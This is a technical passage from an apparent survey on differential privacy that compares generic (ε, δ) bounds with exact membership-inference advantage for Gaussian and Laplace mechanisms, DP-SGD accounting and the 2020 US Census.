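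The difference narrows as the two values of σ converge. The theorem gives an advantage of 16% at ε = 2, 32% at ε = 4 and 59% at ε = 8, while exact calibration allows 20%, 36% and 60%. At ε = 10 the theorem gives 70%, but a Gaussian mechanism that satisfies the stated guarantee has an advantage of at most 68%. The 70% is correct for the classical σ, which is too small to satisfy the guarantee.

Bernau and colleagues also give a formula for the opposite direction, from a chosen advantage ρ to ε. In the July 2021 version of their paper it reads

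ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Φ⁻¹((ρ + 1)/2).

Solving their theorem for ε gives twice this value, so the printed formula is missing a factor of 2. They list an advantage of 0.28 for ε = 2.2 and δ = 0.01, which agrees with the theorem, but putting 0.28 into the printed formula gives an ε of about 1.1, half the listed value.

The effect of the error depends on how someone uses the formula. A person who chooses ε from a target advantage would get half the correct value and add more noise than the target requires. The same paper repeats the formula in its auditing method, which estimates ε from the success of a simulated attack. In an audit, the missing factor would halve the estimate and make the mechanism look more private than it is.

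### The generic and exact figures side by side

The comparison with the generic bound should use the exact σ, because this is the least noise, and so the highest advantage, that ε and δ permit a Gaussian mechanism. The row for ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵ works as follows:

1. The generic bound is (e² − 1)/(e² + 1), or 76%, as before.
2. To find the exact σ, start with a guess of σ = 2Δ, which means μ = 0.5. Then μ/2 = 0.25 and ε/μ = 4.
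3. The left-hand side of Balle and Wang's condition is Φ(−3.75) − e² · Φ(−4.25). The first term is 8.84 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 7.90 × 10⁻⁵, so the difference is 0.94 × 10⁻⁵.
4. That is slightly below the permitted 10⁻⁵, so a little less noise will do. At σ = 1.994Δ, or μ = 0.5015, the difference is 1.00 × 10⁻⁵.
5. The exact advantage is 2Φ(0.2508) − 1 = 2 × 0.599 − 1, or 20%.

The same steps give the other rows, all for δ = 10⁻⁵:

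| ε | μ | Generic bound | Exact advantage | Generic ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.268 | 46% | 11% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 76% | 20% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1.666 | 99.9% | 60% | 1.7 |

The gap still matters at high ε. The ratio in the last column shrinks mainly because no advantage can exceed 100%, while the ratio between the attacker's error rates grows. With even odds of membership, the generic bound at ε = 1 allows an attacker with an error rate of 27%, compared with 45% for the strong adversary against the Gaussian mechanism. At ε = 8, the two error rates are about 0.03% and 20%.

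These rows bear on why known attacks do poorly against models trained with ε of 7 or more. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, call the theoretical guarantees at such values "essentially vacuous" and look for the explanation in what real attackers don't know, such as the other records in the dataset. For a single Gaussian release, part of this can be explained without assuming a weaker attacker. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, someone who knows every other record still has an advantage of only 60%. That guarantee is far from vacuous, but such an attacker still guesses correctly four times out of five, which is a real privacy risk. The remaining difference from what real attacks achieve needs another explanation.

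The exact column applies only to normal noise. Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, design noise for single-number releases by mixing several normal distributions with the same variance but different means. Such a mechanism can satisfy the same ε and δ as a Gaussian one, but it has a different density ratio, so an analyst must calculate its total variation distance separately.

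## Why one pair of ε and δ says little about advantage

A Gaussian mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy for infinitely many pairs of ε and δ. The hospital's count with σ = 5, for instance, satisfies it for ε = 1 with δ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, and also for ε = 0 with δ = 0.08, which is the exact advantage. Organisations usually publish a single pair with a very small δ, and such a pair describes outputs so rare that they barely affect the advantage.

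In the examples below, the hospital adds less noise, with σ = 1. Then μ = 1, and the best attack has an advantage of 38.3%.

### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve gives the lowest false negative rate (FNR) that any attack can reach at each false positive rate (FPR). If the output reveals nothing, the attacker can only guess, and the curve is the straight line FNR = 1 − FPR. The further a curve falls below that line, the less privacy the mechanism gives.

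For the Gaussian mechanism, the curve is

FNR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ),

which is the earlier formula for the highest true positive rate, rewritten for false negatives. A mechanism satisfies μ-GDP if its own trade-off curve never falls below this one.

Someone who knows only one pair of ε and δ has a weaker limit:

FNR ≥ max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · FPR, e^−ε · (1 − δ − FPR)}.

The last two expressions are the two conditions on error rates that Kairouz and colleagues derived, each solved for the false negative rate.

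With μ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the smallest valid ε is 4.38. The limit set by this (ε, δ) pair consists of two straight segments that meet where both error rates are 1.2%. The first segment falls by about 80 percentage points of FNR for every percentage point of FPR, and the second is almost flat along the bottom of the graph. The Gaussian curve bends gradually and passes through the point where both error rates are 30.9%.

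The advantage is the largest vertical gap between a curve and the guessing line, as Ertan and van Dijk (2026) note in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*. Both curves are symmetric, so the gap is largest where the two error rates are equal, and the advantage is 1 minus twice that rate. This gives 38.3% for the Gaussian curve and 97.5%, the generic bound, for the limit set by the pair of ε and δ.

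### The privacy profile

*Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) introduced the privacy profile, the function δ(ε) that gives the smallest δ a mechanism satisfies at each ε. For the Gaussian mechanism, this function is the left-hand side of Balle and Wang's condition.

The profile also has a meaning in terms of attacks. Rearranging the definition of differential privacy shows that, for the worst pair of neighbouring datasets,

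δ(ε) = the maximum over all attacks of TPR − e^ε · FPR.

δ(ε) is a weighted advantage in which a false positive counts e^ε times as much as a true positive. At ε = 0 the two count equally, so the exact advantage is δ(0) for every mechanism, Gaussian or not. *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024) includes this identity. At ε = 4.38 a false positive counts 80 times as much as a true positive, so the attack that scores best almost never guesses "in".

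The full profile and the full trade-off curve carry the same information. To get the profile from the curve, an analyst finds the highest value of TPR − e^ε · FPR on the curve for each ε. To get the curve from the profile, the analyst draws the two-segment limit for every pair and takes the highest limit at each false positive rate. Dong and colleagues prove that neither conversion loses information if the analyst uses the whole profile, but they warn that keeping only the pairs with small δ does lose information.

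The value of a mechanism's profile at one ε therefore does little to determine its values at other ε. Kaissis and colleagues plot the profiles of two settings for private model training that both satisfy ε = 4 with δ = 0.08. The profiles agree at ε = 4 but differ at other values of ε.

### Where the pair touches the curve

Each segment of the pair's limit touches the Gaussian curve at one point. The steep segment touches it at the point given by the attack that maximises TPR − e^ε · FPR. In this attack, the attacker guesses "in" only when the density ratio exceeds e^4.38, or about 80. With σ = 1 and possible true counts of 122 and 123, the ratio at a release t is exp(t − 122.5), so the attacker guesses "in" only when t is above 126.88.

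1. If the person is in the data, the noise has to exceed 3.88. The true positive rate is Φ(−3.88), or about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵.
2. If the person is out, the noise has to exceed 4.88. The false positive rate is Φ(−4.88), or about 5.4 × 10⁻⁷.
3. Multiplying the false positive rate by e^ε gives 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. Subtracting this from the true positive rate leaves 10⁻⁵, which is δ.

At this point, the pair describes the Gaussian mechanism exactly, but the attack detects only about one member in 19,000 and has an advantage of 0.005%. The flat segment touches the curve at the mirror-image attack, which guesses "out" only when the release falls below 118.12.

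Away from these two points the limit is loose:

| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate, μ = 1 | Limit from ε = 4.38, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.001% | 0.055% | 0.081% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 80% |
| 10% | 39% | 98.9% |
| 30.9% | 69.1% | 99.1% |

The attack in the last row has the highest advantage and uses a threshold of 122.5. Given only this pair of ε and δ, the attack could miss fewer than 1% of members, but it actually misses 31%.

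The first column of rates also shows why a small δ comes with a large ε. The best attack's true positive rate is about 9 times its false positive rate (FPR) at an FPR of 1%, 18 times at 0.1% and, according to Kulynych and Honkela, 55 times at 0.001%. For Gaussian noise, this ratio keeps growing as the FPR falls. A pair with a tiny δ must bound attacks with very low FPRs, so it needs a large e^ε. The bound then allows the same high ratio for attacks with high FPRs.

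### Typical outputs and rare ones

The mechanism's privacy loss, the logarithm of the density ratio between its two output distributions, explains the gap. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the distribution of this loss, called the privacy loss distribution, determines almost any useful measure of the difference between the two output distributions.

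When μ = 1 and the person is in the data, the loss is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so about 95% of releases have a loss between −1.5 and 2.5. An ε of 4.38 is 3.88 standard deviations above the mean.

Both δ and the advantage are averages over this distribution. In the form Sarwate and colleagues give,

δ(ε) = the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)),

where L is the privacy loss with the record in. Take a release of 123.5, which has a loss of 1. In the average for ε = 0 it counts with a weight of 1 − e⁻¹, or 0.63. In the average for ε = 4.38 its weight is 0, as is the weight of every other release with a loss below 4.38.

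The advantage therefore depends on all releases with a positive loss, which make up 69% of releases when the person is in the data. The δ of 10⁻⁵ depends on about 0.005% of releases in that case, and these contribute only 0.00005 to the total advantage of 0.383.

The hospital could remove the rare releases without changing the advantage. Suppose it publishes every release above 126.88 as 126.88 and every release below 118.12 as 118.12. For these two datasets, no output would then have a probability ratio above about 98, so the definition holds with ε = 4.59 and δ = 0. The best attack still has an advantage of 38.3%, because every altered release stays on the same side of 122.5. The generic bound for the new ε and δ is 98.0%, slightly higher than before.

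So the gap arises mainly because the generic bound must cover a mechanism whose every output has a loss of ε or −ε, as in randomised response, and not because δ is above 0. With ε = 4.38, every release from that mechanism would make either the person's presence or their absence 80 times as likely as the other. When the person is in the data, the median release from the Gaussian mechanism makes their presence 1.65 times as likely as their absence.

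### The effect of changing δ

The value of δ is partly a convention. An organisation usually sets it well below 1/n for a dataset of n records. Sarwate and colleagues point out the reason: a mechanism that publishes one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy differential privacy with δ = 1/n. A larger dataset therefore usually comes with a smaller δ, even if the mechanism is the same.

The table lists five pairs of ε and δ that the count with σ = 1 satisfies. For each pair, the middle columns give the attack at which the steep segment of the pair's limit touches the Gaussian curve.

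| ε | δ | False positive rate | True positive rate | Generic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 38.3% |
| 1 | 0.127 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 77% |
| 4.38 | 10⁻⁵ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.5% |
| 5.78 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.4% |

Every row describes the same mechanism, which has an exact advantage of 38.3%. If the hospital lowers the δ it reports from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ without changing the noise, the generic bound rises from 97.5% to 99.4%, even though the smaller δ looks more careful.

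If the hospital instead keeps ε at 1 and adds noise to lower δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, μ falls from 0.27 to 0.18, according to the conversion table of Gomez and colleagues. The exact advantage falls from 11% to 7%, but the generic bound stays at 46% because both values of δ are too small to affect it noticeably.

At a fixed ε, the gap between the generic bound and the exact advantage widens as δ shrinks, as a rough calculation shows. When μ and ε are small, the exact advantage is about 0.4μ and the generic bound is about ε/2. If ε lies z standard deviations above the mean loss, then ε is roughly zμ, so the generic bound is about 1.25z times the exact advantage. For ε = 1, z is 3.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and about 5.5 at δ = 10⁻⁹. The approximation gives ratios of 4.5 and 6.8, and the actual ratios are 4.3 and 6.4.

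The pair with ε = 0, in the first row of the table, has a generic bound equal to the exact advantage, but it would be a poor guarantee on its own. It would also allow a mechanism that publishes a person's record in full 38% of the time. Kulynych and colleagues recommend a δ far below 1/n to limit such failures. A pair with a small δ rules out this mechanism but provides little information about typical outputs.

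A reader also cannot recover μ from a published pair without knowing what kind of noise the mechanism used. Gomez and colleagues prove that, for any ε and any δ above 0, some mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP but not μ-GDP for any finite μ. For example, a mechanism that sometimes reveals membership with certainty lets an attacker identify some members with no false positives, which is impossible under μ-GDP with finite μ.

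### Laplace noise stays close to its bound

With Laplace noise, the published ε is much more informative about the advantage. Suppose the hospital adds Laplace noise to its count with ε = 1 and δ = 0. If the person is in the data, half of all releases are 123 or higher and have a privacy loss of exactly 1, the maximum allowed. Another 18% are 122 or lower and have a loss of exactly −1. Only the remaining 32%, between 122 and 123, are weaker evidence.

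The trade-off curve shows the same thing. For false positive rates up to 18%, the best attack on the Laplace count has a true positive rate of exactly e^ε times the false positive rate, so the curve follows the first segment of the limit. Above 50%, the curve follows the second segment. Between those rates, the attack falls short of the limit, and its two error rates are equal at 30.3% instead of the 26.9% that ε allows.

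Balle and colleagues derive the whole profile. For a Laplace mechanism that satisfies a given ε with δ = 0, the smallest δ at any lower value ε′ is

δ(ε′) = 1 − e^((ε′ − ε)/2).

Setting ε′ = 0 gives the exact advantage found earlier, which at ε = 1 is 39% against a generic bound of 46%.

Kaissis and colleagues propose measuring how badly one curve represents another by the smallest distance the higher curve must move both down and to the left so that no part of it lies above the other. Gomez and colleagues call this distance the regret of reporting the lower curve, and find that it is 3.4 percentage points for the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1. The same calculation for the Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 and the pair ε = 4.38, δ = 10⁻⁵ gives 29.6 points. They also prove that two curves' advantages can differ by at most twice this distance. In both cases the difference reaches that maximum, about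 7 points for Laplace noise and 59 for Gaussian noise.

The contrast is greatest at high ε. A Laplace mechanism with ε = 8 has an exact advantage of 98%, so the strong adversary is almost always right. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ has an exact advantage of 60%. Someone who compared only these parameters could easily conclude that the Laplace mechanism was at least as safe against this attack, because it has the same ε and a stricter δ.

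### When ε = 8 is more private than ε = 6

Even among Gaussian mechanisms, the one with the lower published ε can be the less private one. Kulynych gives the example of one mechanism with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and another with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Calculating each mechanism's ε at both values of δ makes the comparison fair:

| Published pair | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ | μ | Exact advantage | Generic bound |
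|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 10⁻⁵) | 6 | 8.3 | 1.31 | 49% | 99.5% |
| (8, 10⁻⁹) | 5.7 | 8 | 1.26 | 47% | 99.9% |

When the two mechanisms are compared at the same δ, the one published with ε = 8 has the lower ε, whichever of the two δ values is used. Its published ε is higher because it lies 5.7 standard deviations above the mean privacy loss, while the other mechanism's ε = 6 lies only 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. The generic bound ranks the two mechanisms in the wrong order because it depends almost entirely on ε when δ is this small.

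The mechanism with μ = 1.26 is also more private at every false positive rate. Adding a little more Gaussian noise to a release from the other mechanism gives exactly the output distribution of the mechanism with μ = 1.26. Any attack that works on the noisier release therefore also works on the less noisy one once this noise is added.

Different kinds of noise may have no such overall ranking. Kaissis and colleagues compare the Gaussian mechanism with σ = 1 to the Laplace mechanism with ε = 1, both for a sensitivity of 1, and find that the curves cross. The Gaussian mechanism has a slightly lower advantage, 38.3% against 39.3%. But at a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can detect 9.2% of members from the Gaussian release and only 2.7% from the Laplace release.

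## Repeated releases and private model training

Organisations rarely publish only one result from a dataset. A hospital may release hundreds of counts from the same records, and training a model privately takes thousands of noisy steps. Each release or step gives the attacker a little more evidence, but the upper bound on the attacker's advantage derived from ε and δ usually rises much faster than the advantage itself.

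### One hundred noisy counts

Suppose the hospital publishes 100 counts, each with independent noise of σ = 10, and one patient could add 1 to all of them. Each count has μ = 0.1, and the best attack on a single count has an advantage of 4.0%. The sensitivity of the whole list is √100 = 10, so the list has μ = 10/10 = 1 and an exact advantage of 38%. In general, Gaussian releases combine as

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²).

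A hundred times as many releases therefore raise μ only tenfold.

The formula also holds when the hospital chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this for advantage by working backwards from the last release. Given any earlier answers, that release is a Gaussian draw whose two possible means differ by at most Δ. Replacing it with a draw whose means differ by exactly Δ never reduces the attacker's advantage. The new draw doesn't depend on the earlier answers, so it can move to the front of the list, and the same argument applies to the release that is now last. Repeating this leaves only independent draws. The proof doesn't cover a hospital that also chooses the amount of noise in response to earlier answers.

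An analyst who has only ε and δ for each count can always get a valid overall guarantee by adding up the ε values and the δ values separately. At δ = 10⁻⁵ each count has ε = 0.34, so four counts together have ε = 1.36. The generic bound on the advantage is then 59%, but the true advantage is 8%. For all 100 counts, the totals are ε = 34 and δ = 0.001, and the generic bound is 100% to more than ten decimal places.

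Better arithmetic recovers part of the loss:

| What the analyst records for each count | Limit on advantage after 100 counts |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.34 and δ = 10⁻⁵, added up | about 100% |
| Advantage of 4.0% only | 98% |
| ε = 0.34 and δ = 10⁻⁵, combined optimally | 91% |
| ε, δ and the advantage of 4.0% | 59% |
| μ = 0.1 | 38% |

The third row uses the composition theorem of Kairouz and colleagues, which gives the tightest limit that follows from the pairs alone. Simple addition assumes that all 100 releases could give the strongest possible evidence in the same direction. The theorem accounts for contradictions between answers, which occur even in the worst mechanism, the leaking version of randomised response. It still treats every count as an answer from that mechanism, with an advantage of 17% instead of 4%. Over many releases, the worst mechanism behaves like a Gaussian one with μ of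 about 3.4.

The fourth row comes from a theorem by Ghazi and Issa, who propose recording a mechanism's total variation distance alongside ε and δ. Including this distance rules out mechanisms whose every output is strong evidence. With δ = 0, the worst remaining mechanism reveals nothing with some probability, about 76% for these counts, and otherwise gives a randomised response. Total variation works poorly without ε, as the second row shows, because the analyst must allow for a mechanism that reveals membership outright 4% of the time. Over 100 releases, such a mechanism would almost always reveal membership at least once.

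The 59% is still well above 38% because three numbers do not fully describe a Gaussian curve. The timing of the conversion to ε and δ also matters. If the hospital combines the μ values first and converts once, it gets the earlier pair of ε = 4.38 and δ = 10⁻⁵ instead of ε = 34. The generic bound for that pair is still 97.5%.

### Training on random batches

Most private training of neural networks uses DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each step works as follows:

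1. The algorithm picks a random batch, including each training example independently with probability q. This is called Poisson sampling.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and uses the result to update the model.

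Here σ is measured in multiples of the clipping length, so a step that used every example would have μ = 1/σ. The analysis assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. The finished model is calculated from those gradients, so an attacker who sees only the model can do no better.

Sampling reduces the attacker's advantage because the attacker doesn't know which steps used the target record. With 10,000 steps, q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8, the record is used in about ten steps. If the attacker knew which ones, μ would be √10/0.8, or about 4, and the advantage would be 95%. Without that knowledge, the advantage is only about 8%.

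In a single step without the record in the dataset, the relevant coordinate of the output, measured in units of C, comes from N(0, σ²), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². With the record in the dataset, the coordinate comes from N(1, σ²) with probability q and from N(0, σ²) otherwise. The distributions differ only when the record is sampled, so the advantage is q · (2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1). Ghazi and Issa show more generally that sampling a fraction q of the records multiplies a mechanism's total variation distance by at most q. The same sampling multiplies δ by q and changes ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

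Over many steps there is no simple formula. The density ratio for the whole run is the product of

1 − q + q · rₜ

over all steps t, where rₜ is the ratio that step t would have if it had certainly used the record. Without sampling, the product depends only on the sum of the outputs, which is why the attacker can reduce 100 counts to one number. With sampling, one very high output is stronger evidence than several moderate ones with the same sum, because it suggests that the record took part in that step. The attacker has to weigh every step separately, and the distribution with the record in is a mixture over 2ᵀ possible patterns of participation for T steps.

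Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the highest possible advantage is still the total variation distance between two explicit distributions, T draws from N(0, σ²) and T draws from the mixture. As with a single release, the number of dimensions doesn't matter. They estimate the distance by simulation:

1. Draw T outputs from one of the two distributions.
2. Divide their density under the other distribution by their density under this one.
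3. Record 1 minus that ratio, or 0 if the ratio is above 1.
4. Repeat many times and take the average.

Every recorded value lies between 0 and 1, so a million repetitions give a standard error of at most 0.05 percentage points. In one DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, the reported limit is about 36%, compared with about 97% from the generic bound.

Pinsker's inequality gives a quicker limit on membership-inference advantage, because it bounds total variation distance by the square root of half the average privacy loss. For a Gaussian release this limit equals μ/2. At μ = 1 it is 50%, compared with an exact advantage of 38%, and at μ = 2 it reaches 100% and no longer constrains the advantage.

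### Accountants and the privacy loss

Simulation gives the advantage, but an organisation usually also wants ε, δ and the trade-off curve. Programs called privacy accountants calculate these from the distribution of the privacy loss. The losses of independent steps add up, so an accountant can compute the distribution for one step and convolve T copies of it, typically with a fast Fourier transform.

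Privacy accounting starts with a dominating pair, two distributions that together cover every pair of neighbouring datasets. The idea comes from *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021), as Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues explain in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* (2024). Distributions P and Q dominate a mechanism if, at every ε, the δ for P and Q is at least as large as the δ for the mechanism's outputs on any two neighbouring datasets. This must hold for negative ε too, because evidence against membership in one step can cancel evidence for it in another. If P and Q dominate one step, then T independent draws from each dominate T steps.

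Kulynych and colleagues use such a pair to calculate attack success directly. Let P describe the output with the record out and Q the output with it in. They define two random variables, both equal to the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's:

- Y is this privacy loss when the output comes from Q.
- X is the same quantity when the output comes from P.

Their Theorem 3.3 states that

η ≤ Pr[Y > 0] − Pr[X > 0].

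The right-hand side is the advantage of an attacker who guesses "in" whenever the total evidence favours membership. For a Gaussian release, the two probabilities are Φ(μ/2) and Φ(−μ/2), so the advantage is Φ(μ/2) − Φ(−μ/2) = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. The theorem is an inequality because a dominating pair may be easier to tell apart than any real pair of output distributions. The bound is exact if some pair of neighbouring datasets produces exactly P and Q.

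The second part of the theorem gives the rest of the trade-off curve. For a chosen false positive rate, the attacker sets a threshold τ so that X exceeds it with at most that probability. The attacker guesses "in" above τ, and on outputs exactly at τ guesses "in" with a probability γ that uses up the remaining false positives. The false negative rate is then

Pr[Y ≤ τ] − γ · Pr[Y = τ].

Two independent answers from the earlier randomised response, which tells the truth three times out of four, show how this works:

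| Answers | Total loss | Probability, person out | Probability, person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "no" | −2 ln 3 | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| One of each | 0 | 6/16 | 6/16 |
| Two "yes" | 2 ln 3 | 1/16 | 9/16 |

The advantage is 9/16 − 1/16 = 50%, the same as for one answer, because a second answer either agrees with the first or cancels it, but the rest of the curve changes. At a false positive rate of 10%, the attacker can guess "in" after two "yes" answers, which accounts for 6.25 percentage points, and on a tenth of the mixed results, which accounts for the other 3.75. The true positive rate is then 9/16 + 0.1 × 6/16 = 60%, compared with 30% after one answer.

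Ties matter in practice because privacy accountants round the privacy loss to a grid, in a way that ensures the resulting bound still holds for the original mechanism. With this method, Kulynych and colleagues calculate the false negative rate at a chosen false positive rate for 10,000 steps of DP-SGD in about half a second, which is fast enough to repeat while searching for a suitable σ.

With sampling, a single step can raise the density ratio without limit but can't lower it below 1 − q, so adding a record and removing one give different privacy profiles. *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) shows that neither order of the two distributions covers both cases. Lebeda and colleagues give a small example in which removing a record needs the larger δ at every ε ≥ 0 after one run, but adding one needs the larger δ at some ε after two runs. Calculating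 δ for both cases and taking the larger value solves the problem. Advantage doesn't have this problem, because total variation distance is the same in either order.

### Replaced records and fixed-size batches

Mahloujifar and colleagues give results for neighbours that differ by one added or removed record. They leave open the exact limits for replacing a record under sampling, and later work has partly answered this question. For Poisson sampling, Lebeda and colleagues prove that the worst case is a dataset in which every record is zero except one, which changes from 1 to −1. An analyst can therefore find the exact advantage for any number of steps T by comparing T draws from a mixture of N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²) with T draws from the corresponding mixture of N(0, σ²) and N(−1, σ²). The proof covers sums in which each record contributes one number between −1 and 1 at each step. Gradients are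 long vectors, so the proof doesn't by itself settle the case of DP-SGD.

Fixed-size batches are harder to analyze. When neighboring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, Lebeda and colleagues show that checking one pair of datasets in both orders can miss the worst case after several runs, at least for Laplace noise. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) derives dominating pairs for this kind of sampling, which give valid upper limits on the risk but may overstate it.

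The sampling method can change ε a great deal even when neighbours differ by an added record. If the batch size is fixed, including the target means leaving out another record. The sum can then move by 2C instead of C, so the algorithm needs twice the noise for the same guarantee. For the 10,000 steps with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8, Lebeda and colleagues calculate ε = 0.80 at δ = 10⁻⁵ with Poisson sampling and ε = 12.98 with fixed-size batches. They warn that many projects shuffle the data and split it into batches but use an accountant that assumes Poisson sampling, so the ε they publish is for an algorithm they didn't run.

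### An image classifier with ε = 8

Gomez and colleagues apply exact accounting to a network that De and colleagues trained in 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Training used σ = 9.4, 2,000 steps and batches averaging 16,384 of the 50,000 training images, so q was about 0.33. The network classified 81.4% of test images correctly, and its published guarantee was ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

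At a false positive rate of 10%, the best attack has a true positive rate of at most 61%. The pair of ε and δ alone would allow 99.95%. (That figure corresponds to an ε of about 7.5, which is what exact accounting gives for these settings. With ε = 8 it would be 99.97%.)

Gomez and colleagues also find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never indicates more privacy than the calculated curve. For this network, μ is 1.57, and the two curves almost coincide. This gives an advantage of 57%, compared with a generic bound of 99.9%. Without random sampling, the same noise and number of steps would give μ = √2000/9.4, or about 4.8, and an advantage of 98%. A table in the same paper lists μ = 1.3 next to the network's accuracy. That value would give an advantage of 48%, but the stated training settings support 1.57.

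A close fit is common. As a rule of thumb, Gomez and colleagues suggest that the fitted μ overstates the advantage by at most 2 percentage points when σ is at least 2 and there are at least 400 steps. Their calculations assume Poisson sampling and datasets that differ by one added or removed record.

### Where the central limit theorem understates risk

A fitted μ is a valid limit, but many papers give a different μ that is only an approximation. The total privacy loss is a sum over many steps, so by the central limit theorem it is close to normal when each step contributes little. Under Poisson sampling this leads to

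μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For the CIFAR-10 network the approximation gives 1.56, close to the fitted 1.57. It does worse when σ is small and the record is rarely sampled, because a few steps can then carry most of the evidence. For the run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and 10,000 steps, it gives μ = 0.194. The table compares the resulting ε with the values that Lebeda and colleagues obtain from a numerical accountant:

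| δ | ε from the accountant | ε from the approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1.19 | 0.90 |

The approximation is too low in every row, and the error grows as δ shrinks, because the normal curve leaves out some of the rare runs with very strong evidence. Advantage depends mainly on typical runs, so the estimate of 8% for this example is much more reliable. But an attacker who accepts very few false positives could do better than the approximate curve allows. Kulynych and colleagues warn that noise chosen with this approximation can fail to meet the privacy target.

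The approximation nevertheless explains why some valid bounds look worse than published asymptotic ones. Ghazi and Issa apply their three-number method to 15 passes over 60,000 records in batches of 256. Their bound is tighter than those from Kairouz and colleagues' theorem and an older accountant, but looser than the central-limit curve of Dong and colleagues. That curve holds only in the limit of many steps, whereas Ghazi and Issa's method is designed for a finite number.

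### The 2020 US Census

The US Census Bureau protected its 2020 results with the TopDown algorithm. It adds whole-number noise from a discrete version of the normal distribution to counts at eight geographical levels, from the nation down to the block. It then adjusts the noisy counts to make them consistent. This adjustment gives an attacker no new information about the confidential records.

The Bureau tracked the total with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). Its parameter, ρ, adds up over releases and equals μ²/2 for the Gaussian mechanism. A bound based on ρ alone is looser than the exact curve. Su, Su and Wang (2024) measured the difference in *The 2020 United States Decennial Census Is More Private Than You (Might) Think* by treating each level as ten queries with equal noise and calculating the trade-off curves directly. At the state level, ε fell from 7.79 to 6.57 at δ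 = 10⁻⁵ without any change to the data. The Bureau could instead have cut the noise variance by 15% to 25%, depending on the level, for nearly the same privacy.

Gomez and colleagues repeated the analysis in a few seconds and found that a Gaussian curve with μ = 2.702 closely describes the whole algorithm. The rule for combining releases gives almost the same number. If one person changes each query by 1, ten queries with noise variance σ² contribute 10/σ² to μ². The state level, with a variance of 5, contributes 2.0, and the block level, with a variance of 457, contributes 0.02. The eight contributions add to 7.30, so μ is √7.30, or about 2.70.

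That μ corresponds to an advantage of 82%. The state counts alone would give 52%, and the block counts alone 6%. Under exact accounting, the census was more private than its published parameters implied, but a strong adversary with all the noisy counts would still guess membership correctly about nine times out of ten.

Even 82% may be too low, because the Bureau's guarantee concerns the replacement of one record. Replacing an adult with a child, for example, changes the counts of both adults and children. In *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, Su, Su and Wang (2026) redo the calculation for replacement and for unequal noise. The file they study has a published budget of ρ = 4.9622, at which a continuous Gaussian mechanism would have μ = 3.15 and an advantage of 88%. They also show that continuous formulas are not exact here, because the probabilities for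 sums of whole-number noise oscillate around the smooth curve, and with only 80 queries the difference is not negligible at the precision the Bureau requires.

Adding ε values gave a looser privacy bound than necessary for a separate census file, the data used to redraw electoral districts. The Bureau announced ε = 19.61, which Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, trace to the sum of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, both at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Adding the two ρ values first and converting the total to ε gives 17.44.

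Both values of ε allow an attack that is almost always right. The original ρ of 2.63 is more informative because it limits the true positive rate to about 70% at a false positive rate of 1%, according to calculations by Terada and colleagues. If the noise were continuous and Gaussian, the exact curve with μ = 2.29 would lower that limit to 49%.

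## What advantage leaves out

Advantage is an average over everything a mechanism might release, so an advantage of 38% can arise when every release is moderate evidence about membership, or when most releases are weak evidence and a few are very strong.

### Rare guesses that are usually right

Randomised response that reports the true answer with probability 69.1% has the same exact advantage, 38.3%, as the hospital's count with σ = 1 (μ = 1). The best attack on either mechanism has a true positive rate of 69.1% and a false positive rate of 30.9%, a ratio of 2.24.

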